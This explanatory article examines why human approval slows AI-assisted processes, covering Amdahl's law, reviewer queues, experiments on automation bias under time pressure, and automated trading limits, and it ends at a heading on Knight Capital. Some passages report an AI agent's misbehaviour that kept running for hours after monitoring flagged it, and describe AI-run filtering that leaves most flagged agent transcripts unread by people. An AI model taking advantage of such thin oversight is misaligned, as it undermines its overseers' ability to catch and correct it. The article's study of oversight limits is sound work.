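# Fast human approval of AI recommendations and the human limit on decision speed

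## How a human approval step limits the speed of a process

In many organisations, a computer program recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. The program might score an insurance claim or mark a suspicious patch on an X-ray, and nothing further happens until an authorised person approves. This arrangement is called *human in the loop*. Organisations adopt it because a person may catch errors and can answer for the outcome, but approval takes time. Computers have become far faster at producing recommendations, while people have not become much faster at reading them, so an approval that was once a small part of a long job can now take up most of it.

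The usual alternative is a *human on the loop*: the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A slow person has a different effect in each case. In the loop, every minute of human delay is a minute in which nothing happens. On the loop, the machine keeps acting during that minute, so the delay costs no time but lets a mistake run further. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give an example from OpenAI. The company's monitoring software flagged an AI agent's misbehaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the run ended only 2.5 hours after that. (An agent here means an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.)

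*Approval latency* is the time between a recommendation reaching a person and that person's decision on it, including both the wait in the inbox and the examination. *Throughput* is the number of decisions completed per hour or day. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each recommendation completes ten an hour. Adding four more such reviewers raises throughput to fifty an hour and can shorten the wait in the inbox, but each examination still takes six minutes.

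*Rubber-stamping* means approving a recommendation without an examination that could have led to its rejection. Speed alone doesn't show whether this has happened, since some questions, such as whether a payment is below the limit, take only two seconds to answer. The *override rate*, the share of recommendations that the reviewer rejects or changes, doesn't show it either, because a rate of 1% is consistent with both an excellent machine checked by a careful reviewer and a poor machine checked by an inattentive one. To tell these cases apart, Pistillo and colleagues propose mixing in deliberately flawed recommendations and counting how many the reviewers stop. The Transportation Security Administration already does this with airport screeners in the United States by projecting fictitious weapons onto their live X-ray images.

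A reviewer who examines a recommendation can still show *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough independent checking. This can lead to an error of commission, in which the person follows wrong advice, for instance by approving a drug dose that the software miscalculated. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which the person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Approval steps offer little protection against omission errors because the reviewer usually sees only what the machine has put forward. For example, spending an hour on each flagged claim won't help a reviewer find a fraudulent claim that the software missed.

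### Amdahl's law

The standard way to calculate how much one slow step costs comes from computer engineering. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a machine would bring limited gains, because some parts of a program have to run one after another. The argument became known as Amdahl's law, and it works just as well for an office as for a computer:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

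*Speedup* is the old duration of the process divided by the new one, so a speedup of 2 means the process takes half as long. Here p is the share of the old duration that the improvement affects, and s is the factor by which that share gets faster. If the old duration is 1, the unimproved part still takes 1 − p, and the improved part now takes p/s. The new duration is therefore (1 − p) + p/s, so the speedup is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

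As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches its limit of 1/(1 − p). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives an example in which writing a candidate design takes up 20% of a project's time. A tool that does this 20 times faster speeds up the project by a factor of only 1.235, and an infinitely fast tool would raise that to 1.25.

Suppose a 100-hour process consists of 85 hours of analysis, 10 hours of human approval and 5 hours of fixed waiting, such as a legal notice period. Each is a *serial step*, one that must finish before the next can begin, so its duration adds directly to the total. If a new machine makes the analysis 100 times faster, p is 0.85 and s is 100, and the formula gives an overall speedup of 1/(0.15 + 0.0085), or about 6.3. The process now takes 15.85 hours. Approval has gone from 10% of the total to 63%, although it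 still takes 10 hours.

At this point, a faster machine would help very little. Even instantaneous analysis would save only another 51 minutes and raise the speedup to 6.7, while cutting the approval from ten hours to ten minutes would save almost ten hours and raise the speedup to 16.6.

| What happens to the 100-hour process | Analysis | Approval | Fixed waiting | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
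| Nothing changes | 85 h | 10 h | 5 h | 100 h | 1 |
| Analysis 100 times faster, approval as before | 0.85 h | 10 h | 5 h | 15.85 h | 6.3 |
| The same, with approval in 10 minutes | 0.85 h | 0.17 h | 5 h | 6.02 h | 16.6 |
| The same, with no approval at all | 0.85 h | 0 h | 5 h | 5.85 h | 17.1 |
| Analysis and approval both take no time | 0 h | 0 h | 5 h | 5 h | 20 |

An organisation that has bought the faster machine can keep the careful review for a speedup of 6.3, let the reviewer rubber-stamp for 16.6, or remove the reviewer for 17.1. Rubber-stamping takes only ten minutes, so an organisation that has drifted into it would gain little speed by dropping the approval step, and may have legal reasons to keep it. Under all three options, the five hours of waiting cap the speedup at 20.

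The table omits *rework*, the time later spent correcting, appealing or reversing decisions that review should have caught. Ten hours of rework would cancel the whole gain from quick approval. The table also doesn't show how much of the original ten hours was waiting and how much was reading. If the file sat in an inbox for nine and a half hours and the reviewer read it for thirty minutes, the organisation could cut most of the latency without losing any scrutiny. But if the reviewer read for all ten hours, a ten-minute review can't be as thorough.

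The incentive to shorten or remove the human step grows as the other steps speed up. Saving one hour cuts a 100-hour process by 1%, but it cuts the 15.85-hour version by more than 6%. Pistillo and colleagues apply this reasoning to companies that use AI agents to develop new AI. They argue that the more of the work a company automates, the more it loses by leaving the remaining steps to people, and they expect competition between the companies to lead them to remove those human steps too.

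### How well the formula fits real work

Amdahl's law gives an upper limit on speedup, and real processes tend to stay below it. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which teams of AI agents of various sizes completed timed tasks. Larger teams were barely faster on tasks made up mostly of serial steps. Even on tasks that the agents could readily split up, the speedup fell well short of that limit.

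Real work is also rarely a single chain of steps. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that elapsed time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must wait for one another, and on whether the people involved are available. If a review board meets on Thursdays, a draft ready on Monday is reviewed no sooner than one ready on Wednesday. But a reviewer who reads the first half of a document while the machine writes the second half adds less than their full reading time to the total.

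The clearest reports of the effect come from the AI company Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Human review of that code then became a new bottleneck, which the company describes as a sign of Amdahl's law. Anthropic responded in part with an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's claude.ai website.

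The problem extends beyond programmers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that non-technical staff would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produce. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, in the same study, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, waiting for human input. By the formula, infinitely fast agents could shorten such a session by a factor of at most 1.25, while people who answered instantly could shorten it by a factor of five.

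I'd be careful with that 80%, though.

A person who runs several agent sessions at once is fully occupied even though most of the sessions are idle at any given moment, so idle agents don't necessarily mean late work. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

### The novelty bottleneck

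Amdahl's law takes the human share of the work as given, though better AI might shrink it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which better agents reduce human effort, but that effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task.

The model treats a task as a series of E decisions. A fraction of them, written ν (the Greek letter nu), are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. Human effort, H, has four parts. The person specifies what they want on the novel decisions, which costs about ν for each decision in the task. They also verify the output, correct errors and break the task into pieces that an agent can handle, at costs per decision of c_v, c_c and c_d. Adding these up gives:

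H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

The bracket is the coefficient, the amount of human effort per decision. The exponent on E is 1, so a task twice as large takes twice the human effort. Better agents make the bracket smaller but don't change the exponent. Liang adds that the model has no intermediate case, such as effort that grows with the square root of the task size. The person's effort stays constant if all four terms in the bracket are zero, and otherwise grows in proportion to E.

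Five assumptions produce this result:

- The decisions are roughly independent, and each needs a similar, small amount of instruction.
- Every decision is either novel or routine, and the novel fraction stays constant as tasks grow.
- Checking takes effort in proportion to the amount of output.
- The person knows what they want before the work begins.
- The agent does not learn during the task.

Liang acknowledges that the model's results depend heavily on its assumptions, and calls adding the four terms "essentially bookkeeping". An agent that learned on the job could be an exception to the pattern, because it would need fewer and fewer instructions over time. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail.

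The assumption about checking looks even weaker, at least in mathematics. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with around 10,000 agents running for 88 hours. One person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through the text the agents generated. Nobody had to read it all, because a computer could check the proof. Liang allows for such cases, and the model applies best where no automatic check exists, as with a business strategy or a piece of writing.

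Liang also ran simulations to illustrate the model, and says they don't prove it. In one setting, 30% of decisions are novel and take one unit of effort each to specify. Checking takes 0.05 units per decision, and the agent makes an average of 0.245 errors per decision, each of which takes two units to correct. These add up to 0.84 units per decision (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.49), and the simulation returned 0.841. With a more capable agent and the same share of novel decisions, the figure fell to 0.360, while the exponent stayed at 1.004. The simulations do not test the model, because every simulated decision adds the same expected effort whatever the size of the task, which all but guarantees an exponent near 1.

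The outside evidence in the paper doesn't establish the exponent's value either. Liang cites a trial by the research organisation METR in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025. That trial compared work with and without AI, but estimating the exponent requires comparing human effort on small tasks with human effort on large ones.

For a task of a given size, the coefficient matters far more than the exponent, and it can fall substantially. Suppose a person checks an agent's work often enough that each stretch between checks has at least an 80% chance of being free of errors. By Liang's formula, an agent that gets 95% of steps right needs a check every 4 steps. At 99% the interval is 22 steps, and at 99.9% it is 223. A 100-step job therefore needs about 25 checks at 95% accuracy, four or five at 99%, and none at 99.9%.

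The model also leaves out the errors that hasty approval can let through. In the simulations, the person corrects every error the agent fails to fix, however little they check, so less checking reduces human effort without letting more errors through. A reviewer who approved everything without checking would therefore appear to save effort with no downside.

### Why reviewers hurry

A backlog alone can lead a reviewer to start rubber-stamping, even one who is diligent and doesn't trust the machine. Suppose a proper examination takes six minutes, so one reviewer can handle ten recommendations an hour. If the machine sends twelve, the backlog grows by two an hour, reaching 16 after an eight-hour day and 80 after a five-day week. Those 80 would take a full working day to review, so a recommendation that arrives then will wait eight working hours before it is examined.

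The backlog keeps growing until the machine sends fewer recommendations, the organisation adds reviewers, or the reviewer spends less time on each item. If the first two don't happen, the arrival rate limits the time the reviewer can spend on each item. At 12 recommendations an hour, one reviewer can spend at most five minutes on each. At 60 an hour the limit is one minute, and at 600 it is six seconds.

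Delays build up even before the reviewer reaches full capacity, because recommendations arrive in bunches. For one reviewer, with random arrivals and examination times, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average approval latency as 1/(μ − λ) hours, where μ is the number of recommendations the reviewer can examine per hour and λ is the number that arrive per hour, which must be smaller than μ. If the reviewer can examine 10 an hour, the average latency is 30 minutes when eight arrive per hour, one hour when nine arrive, and two hours when 9.5 arrive.

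The same formula shows why hurrying is so tempting. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, a reviewer who cuts each examination from six minutes to five raises μ from 10 to 12, which reduces the average latency by 80%, from two hours to 24 minutes. The reviewer and their manager see the improvement the same day, whereas a wrongly approved recommendation may not be discovered for months, if ever.

Adding reviewers lets a process handle more cases without shortening any review, and it should work well for separate cases such as insurance claims. It works less well when the decisions affect one another, as changes to a shared program do, because the reviewers have to coordinate. Liang extends the novelty model to teams and finds that the fastest possible team finishes a large task in 100 units of time without AI and in about 55 with agents that multiply each person's output by ten. Both figures depend on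 Liang's illustrative assumptions about how much coordination slows a team.

Hiring more reviewers can't keep up when recommendations arrive by the thousand. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident at an AI company that sets off 5,000 alerts when staff can review about 50 a week, so the backlog would take 100 weeks to clear. To clear it in one week, staff would have to review each alert in a hundredth of the usual time. They concede that it is unclear how much reviewers could speed up in an emergency. They think this volume forces reviewers either to rubber-stamp or to hand the reviewing to more AI.

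Anthropic has largely taken the second course in monitoring its own agents. Its software flags roughly 100,000 session transcripts a week, and other AI systems filter and summarise them until about 50 remain for people to read. People can review those 50 carefully, but nobody reviews the rest. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has not extensively evaluated either the summarising or the human review that follows it.

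## Experiments on people checking AI advice in a hurry

A reviewer with a growing backlog has less time for each recommendation. To test whether this leads people to approve more bad ones, researchers have given them advice that is sometimes wrong and put some of them under a time limit. Hurry usually makes people less accurate, but it doesn't reliably make them accept more wrong advice.

Someone solving a puzzle in a hurry may reject the machine's wrong answer but still fail by giving a wrong answer of their own. In an approval step, a reviewer who rejects a bad recommendation has stopped it, even if they don't know what the right one would have been. The relevant figure for approvals is therefore the share of wrong advice that people accepted, with and without the time limit.

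### Logic puzzles with a 30-second limit

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments using puzzles that have an intuitive but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

Participants worked through seven such puzzles, and most could consult a version of ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on others. It sounded confident either way. Participants didn't have to open the chatbot or follow its advice.

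In the first experiment, with 359 people and no time limit, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. People who consulted it and got a wrong answer followed that answer 79.8% of the time. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer by themselves. The 14-point fall in accuracy, compared with people who had no chatbot, is a better measure of the harm.

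The second experiment added the time limit. Of its 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 had no time limit. On one randomly placed puzzle without the chatbot, the success rate was 46.9% without the timer and 32.6% with it. On the other puzzles, it was 51.9% without the timer and 38.9% with it. But people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the timer (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

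The timer had a bigger effect when the advice was correct. People followed the chatbot's correct answers 80.3% of the time without the timer and 67.4% with it. Some of that gap probably comes from people who ran out of time, since Shaw and Nave counted an unanswered puzzle as wrong. If they also counted it as not following the advice, the 72.3% figure understates how often people accepted wrong advice when they did answer. In a human-in-the-loop process, by contrast, a recommendation usually stays pending if the reviewer misses the deadline.

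Some press accounts gave a different impression. The Korean news site Digital Today wrote that people became more likely to accept wrong AI answers as time pressure increased. Ars Technica's *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) reported that the timer made people 12 percentage points less likely to correct the faulty AI. That figure is accurate but easy to misread as a 12-point rise in acceptance.

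Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments and looked only at cases where someone had consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer. With the timer, the share who rejected that answer and solved the puzzle fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%. The share who rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. That leaves a rise of only about 4 points in acceptance, so most of the change was in how often people solved the puzzle after rejecting the advice.

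The pooled analysis gives the press accounts some support. Shaw and Nave estimate that the timer roughly tripled the odds of accepting a wrong answer rather than correcting it (odds ratio 3.19). But the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so it nearly includes 1, which would mean no effect. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, described the timed experiment more accurately, reporting that the limit reduced accuracy while reliance on the chatbot remained strong.

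Time pressure also changes how accurate a chatbot must be to be worth consulting. Among people who opened the chatbot at least twice, those with the timer solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was set to be right and 12.1% when it was set to be wrong. Without the chatbot, participants with the timer solved 32.6%. By these figures, a chatbot would help a hurried person if it were right more than about 35% of the time, compared with about 44% for someone without the timer. Both thresholds are rough because people chose how often to consult the chatbot, but they suggest why deferring to a machine can be a sensible response to a deadline.

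### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Professionals might behave differently from volunteers solving puzzles. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative.

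Each participant estimated 20 images alone. After a two-week break, they estimated the same images again with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model, highly accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues counted a case as automation bias if a person's estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold when they worked alone, but on the wrong side after they saw AI advice that was also on the wrong side. One common form of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells. Automation bias occurred in 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change the count, with 19 cases among the 280 estimates made under the countdown and 19 among the 280 made without it.

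In those cases, the final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. However, the difference in severity could easily be due to chance, since each average rests on 19 cases and the individual errors varied widely. The researchers ran no significance test on it.

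Their stronger evidence comes from all the estimates together. For each image they calculated how far the person had moved towards the AI:

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

Here, I is the person's initial estimate, A is the AI's estimate and F is the person's final estimate. The vertical bars mean only the size of each difference counts. If a pathologist first estimated 20%, the AI estimated 40% and the pathologist settled on 30%, reliance is 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its estimate.

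Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). If the pathologist and the AI start 20 points apart, the extra reliance moves the final estimate by about one point. That could still change a decision when the estimate is close to the threshold.

No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 reversals may just be pathologists' inconsistency from one fortnight to the next. This also makes it hard to say exactly how much the AI helped, though on average it seemed to help a good deal. The average error fell from 13.6 points alone to 11.7 with the AI when there was no countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was one. Hurried pathologists with the AI came slightly closer to the truth than unhurried pathologists without it, although they were seeing the images for the second time.

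The results are less favourable at the 25% threshold, where people followed the AI from a right answer to a wrong one in 38 cases and from a wrong answer to a right one in 29. An approval is a yes-or-no decision, so it resembles this threshold count more than the average error. An organisation that tracked only average error could miss this kind of loss.

### Judging before or after seeing the advice

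The clearest case of hurry making people more likely to accept AI advice comes from a slightly earlier study, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024). Members of the public prescribed medicines to fictional sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, so participants had to work through the rules to find the best treatment. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time, and it gave a short reason.

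Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the recommendation. Participants under time pressure had two clocks on the screen, one for the whole session and one that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle. The second clock turned red at zero, but participants could still answer.

In the larger of two experiments, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with the clocks throughout or without them. The results below are for the two arrangements and a group without AI. Accuracy is a score from 0 to 1, with half a point for an inferior medicine. "Flawed advice followed" is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that matched the participant's answer.

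| When the advice came | Clocks | Time per puzzle | Accuracy | Flawed advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | No | 86 s | 0.66 | – |
| No advice | Yes | 44 s | 0.51 | – |
| With the puzzle | No | 76 s | 0.77 | 41% |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 41 s | 0.74 | 59% |
| After the person's own answer | No | 79 s | 0.79 | 36% |
| After the person's own answer | Yes | 55 s | 0.76 | 44% |

When the advice came with the puzzle, the clocks raised acceptance of flawed advice from 41% to 59%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.008). When the advice came after the person's own answer, acceptance rose less, from 36% to 44%, an increase Swaroop and colleagues call marginal.

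The problem barely shows in average accuracy, which fell by only three points in both arrangements because the AI was right most of the time and an inferior medicine still earned half a point. A manager who looked at speed and average accuracy would probably prefer to show the advice straight away. Under time pressure, people took 41 seconds per puzzle (about 88 an hour) when they saw the advice straight away, and 55 seconds (about 65 an hour) when they had to give their own answer first.

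Whether it is worth answering before seeing the AI's advice, which is slower, depends on how much harm a bad approval does. About 40 of every 100 puzzles came with flawed advice. Hurried participants who saw the advice immediately followed about 24 of those 40 recommendations, and those who answered first followed about 18. Answering first took an extra 1,400 seconds per 100 puzzles, or about four minutes for each of the six flawed recommendations it stopped people from following. If a bad approval leads to more than four minutes of rework, answering first saves time overall. The figures would be different for any other task, but an organisation could do the same calculation with its own.

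In their other experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. People who saw the advice with the puzzle followed 51% of the flawed recommendations without the clocks and 56% with them, not a significant difference (p = 0.13). This is probably because people who had worked through a block against the clock kept working in much the same way when the clock was gone. If this carries over to real jobs, clearing a backlog may not restore careful review straight away.

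Swaroop and colleagues also found that some people were consistently more prone to follow flawed advice. How often a participant did so in the first half of a session predicted how often they did in the second. On hard puzzles under time pressure, this group scored 55% when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The less credulous group did about equally well either way and was faster when it saw the advice immediately. An organisation could therefore save time by asking only the more credulous reviewers to judge first. The analysis was exploratory, though, and these experiments haven't shown that sorting reviewers this way works.

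### Paying people to catch mistakes

If hurry isn't the main reason people accept wrong advice, giving them more time may not help much. In their third experiment, which had 450 participants and no time limit, Shaw and Nave tried changing participants' motivation. About half of the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

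People in the ordinary group overrode wrong advice 20.0% of the time, compared with 42.3% in the group with pay and feedback. The group with pay and feedback also followed the chatbot's correct answers more often, 92.2% of the time against 87.6%. If they had simply become more suspicious of the chatbot, they would have followed its correct answers less often.

Even so, people given pay and feedback accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The treatment also made people better at the puzzles in general, which explains part of the improvement. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the success rate was 42.4% in the ordinary group and 64.2% in the group with pay and feedback.

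The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which would be harder for an employer to copy. A participant who trusted the chatbot and then saw "incorrect" learned within seconds that it could be wrong, but a reviewer who approves a bad insurance claim may never hear about it. Employers could provide quick feedback by planting errors, like the fictitious weapons shown to airport screeners. Shaw and Nave didn't combine pay and feedback with the 30-second limit, so their results don't show whether either would help a reviewer who has no time to act on it.

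In related experiments, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026, *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*) asked 3,132 people difficult questions that they could decline to answer, choosing questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, people almost stopped declining. They were right only about a third as often as people without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes made people seek and follow the advice less and decline more often, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

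Reviewers often have the same third option, since they can send a difficult case to a colleague or ask for more information. Organisations that allow quick approvals often count on reviewers to pick out the cases that need longer. The results of Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a ready answer can weaken that judgement, and that incentives only partly restore it.

### Why the results differ

One likely explanation for the disagreement is that people in the two experiments were doing different amounts of checking before they were hurried. In Shaw and Nave's timed experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed about three-quarters of its wrong answers even with unlimited time. In the alien experiment, the figure without time pressure was 41%, so more people were catching flawed advice and a deadline could reduce checking further. A faster queue would therefore reduce scrutiny much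 more for a careful reviewer than for one who already rubber-stamps.

The effort of getting the advice also matters. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open the chatbot and ask, which used up some of their 30 seconds. In the alien task, the recommendation was already on the screen, so participants could accept it with a click but had to work through the rules to check it. Like the alien task, most approval software shows reviewers the recommendation whether or not they want it.

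Hurry can also reduce reliance on AI advice, depending on when people are hurried. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people made an initial judgement, saw the AI's advice and then had a chance to revise. Giving people less time for the initial judgement didn't consistently increase their reliance on the AI, but giving them less time to revise usually reduced it. This makes sense if changing an answer takes effort, because hurried people would then keep the answer they already have, which is the AI's if they see its advice first and their own if they judge first.

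Rosbach and colleagues cite a similar result from Rieger and Manzey (2022), who observed less reliance on automation in time-critical conditions. Less reliance isn't necessarily better, because a lack of time can keep people from benefiting from good advice as well as from checking bad advice before it does harm.

Rejecting advice can also take more work than accepting it, even without counting the effort of checking it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had extracted. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. Many workplaces have the same imbalance. A reviewer may be able to approve with one click but have to write a justification for each rejection, which gives them a reason to approve even when they have time to check. Removing that extra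 work might raise the override rate more than adding a few seconds of reading time.

Expertise seems to protect people somewhat. Among the pathology staff, those with more years of experience relied less on the AI. Those who had been more confident when working alone also relied on it slightly less, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have checked the AI's advice. Experienced people can also reject good advice, so lower reliance doesn't by itself mean better decisions.

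### From short experiments to a full day of approvals

None of these experiments resembles a job in which someone approves recommendations all day. Shaw and Nave's participants solved seven puzzles, the pathology staff judged 20 images per round, and the people treating aliens worked for 20 minutes. Such short sessions can't show what happens after six hours, or after six months in which the machine has nearly always been right. Shaw told Dolan that the puzzle experiments demonstrated the effect cleanly but didn't fully describe how people use AI, and that the next step is to study medical, legal and educational settings.

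The biggest difference from real work may be how often the advice was wrong. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the alien doctor's assistant gave flawed advice about 40% of the time. An organisation would be unlikely to keep such an unreliable system. If only one recommendation in a hundred is bad, a reviewer has much less reason to look for errors and gets much less practice at spotting them. The experiments may therefore make reviewers look more alert than they would be at work. At a 1% error rate, 14 people solving seven puzzles each would meet about one wrong answer between them, so a realistic experiment would have to be far larger or longer.

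Other differences between experiments and real work could make professionals look worse than they are. A pathologist at work knows the patient's history and can look at other slides, and Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that leaving these out may have made participants less diligent. Professionals also answer for their decisions, unlike volunteers treating fictional aliens in an experiment. On a familiar case, an expert may see in two seconds what a beginner would need a minute to work out.

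A countdown is also a crude substitute for a heavy workload. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in pathology comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a timer on each one. A reviewer with a queue can decide how to divide the time. Someone with 60 cases and an hour could give 50 of them 30 seconds each and the other ten three and a half minutes each, which a fixed limit of one minute per case would prevent. But this only works if the reviewer can tell which ten cases are difficult, and confidently worded AI advice may make them all look easy.

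Researchers have also run experiments on tasks closer to everyday approval work, including a trial of permission prompts with 1,053 testers and an experiment on reading mammograms.

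## Electronic trading: people set the limits and machines place the orders

Even the most hurried people in those experiments had several seconds for each decision, far more than electronic trading allows. On 6 May 2010, high-speed trading firms in a single American futures market traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, too fast for anyone to approve each order. Trading firms therefore have staff set limits in advance on how much the software may trade and at what prices. Other software checks each order against those limits, and people watch the results and can halt trading.

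This is a human-on-the-loop arrangement in which software also enforces the limits people set. Software can stop a faulty machine much sooner than a person watching it can, because checking an order against a limit takes software only a fraction of a second.

Limits come in two forms. A *hard block* stops an order that exceeds the limit, and the trader can't override it. A *soft block* shows a warning that the trader may dismiss. This leaves the decision on that order to the trader, so a soft block only works if they read the warning.

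### The rules on limits and kill functions

The main American rule is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted it in November 2010 for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled a case against one such broker, sets out the requirements. Brokers need controls that stop orders with abnormal prices or sizes, apparent duplicates, and orders that would take the broker or a customer past a pre-set credit or capital limit. They must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

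The controls have to act before an order reaches the market, so a screen that shows staff what the firm has already bought doesn't satisfy the rule, however closely they watch it.

The equivalent European Union requirements come from MiFID II, a broad law on financial markets, and a detailed technical standard called RTS 6. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforces them. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to a Citigroup company lists the main MiFID II duties. Firms must check the price, value and volume of orders before sending them, and monitor all their trading in real time for signs of disorder. They also need a *kill function*, which cancels all unexecuted orders immediately. Someone designated by senior management must approve new trading systems, which can go live only with predefined limits.

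A kill function can't undo completed trades, so how much it limits losses depends on how quickly someone decides to use it.

### The Flash Crash and the five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited version of their summary.

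The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m., with markets already falling on news of the European debt crisis, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

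High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells rapidly and never holds much for long, bought many of the first contracts and soon began selling them on. This added to the trading volume, so the fund company's program sold faster, even though few lasting buyers had appeared. The E-mini's price fell by about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. High-frequency traders then passed contracts among themselves, trading over 27,000 in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price dropped a further 1.7% in those seconds, and offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of their level that morning.

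At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but none could execute. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then began to rise. The fund company's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then, and it kept selling the rest until about 2:51 as the price recovered.

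No person had to approve the pause. Nobody could find out what was happening in five seconds, but some buyers returned in that time. The regulators thought the pause had worked, though one pause at the bottom of one crash can't prove that it caused the recovery. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, studied the trading records of individual accounts, concluded that high-frequency traders had worsened the crash without causing it, and recommended wider use of short automatic pauses. An official advisory committee also judged that the pause had worked well, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported the committee's concern that five seconds might be too short after a major news event. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from CME Group, which owns the exchange, describes a two-minute pause if S&P 500 futures move by more than 3.5% within an hour outside US trading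 hours.

Slower, human decisions made things worse in the market for individual shares. At about 2:45, many firms' trading systems paused automatically so that staff could work out whether the prices were data errors and whether some catastrophe had happened that they hadn't yet heard about. Some firms went back to manual trading but couldn't keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume, and many others withdrew. With so few firms still trading, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

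The E-mini pause stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas firms that paused their own machines removed buyers from a market where sell orders kept arriving. Pausing to let people think may be prudent for one firm, but it can leave too few buyers if many others do the same. The SEC and the exchanges soon introduced a trial system that stopped trading in a share across the United States for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five.

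### Knight Capital: 45 minutes to stop a machine

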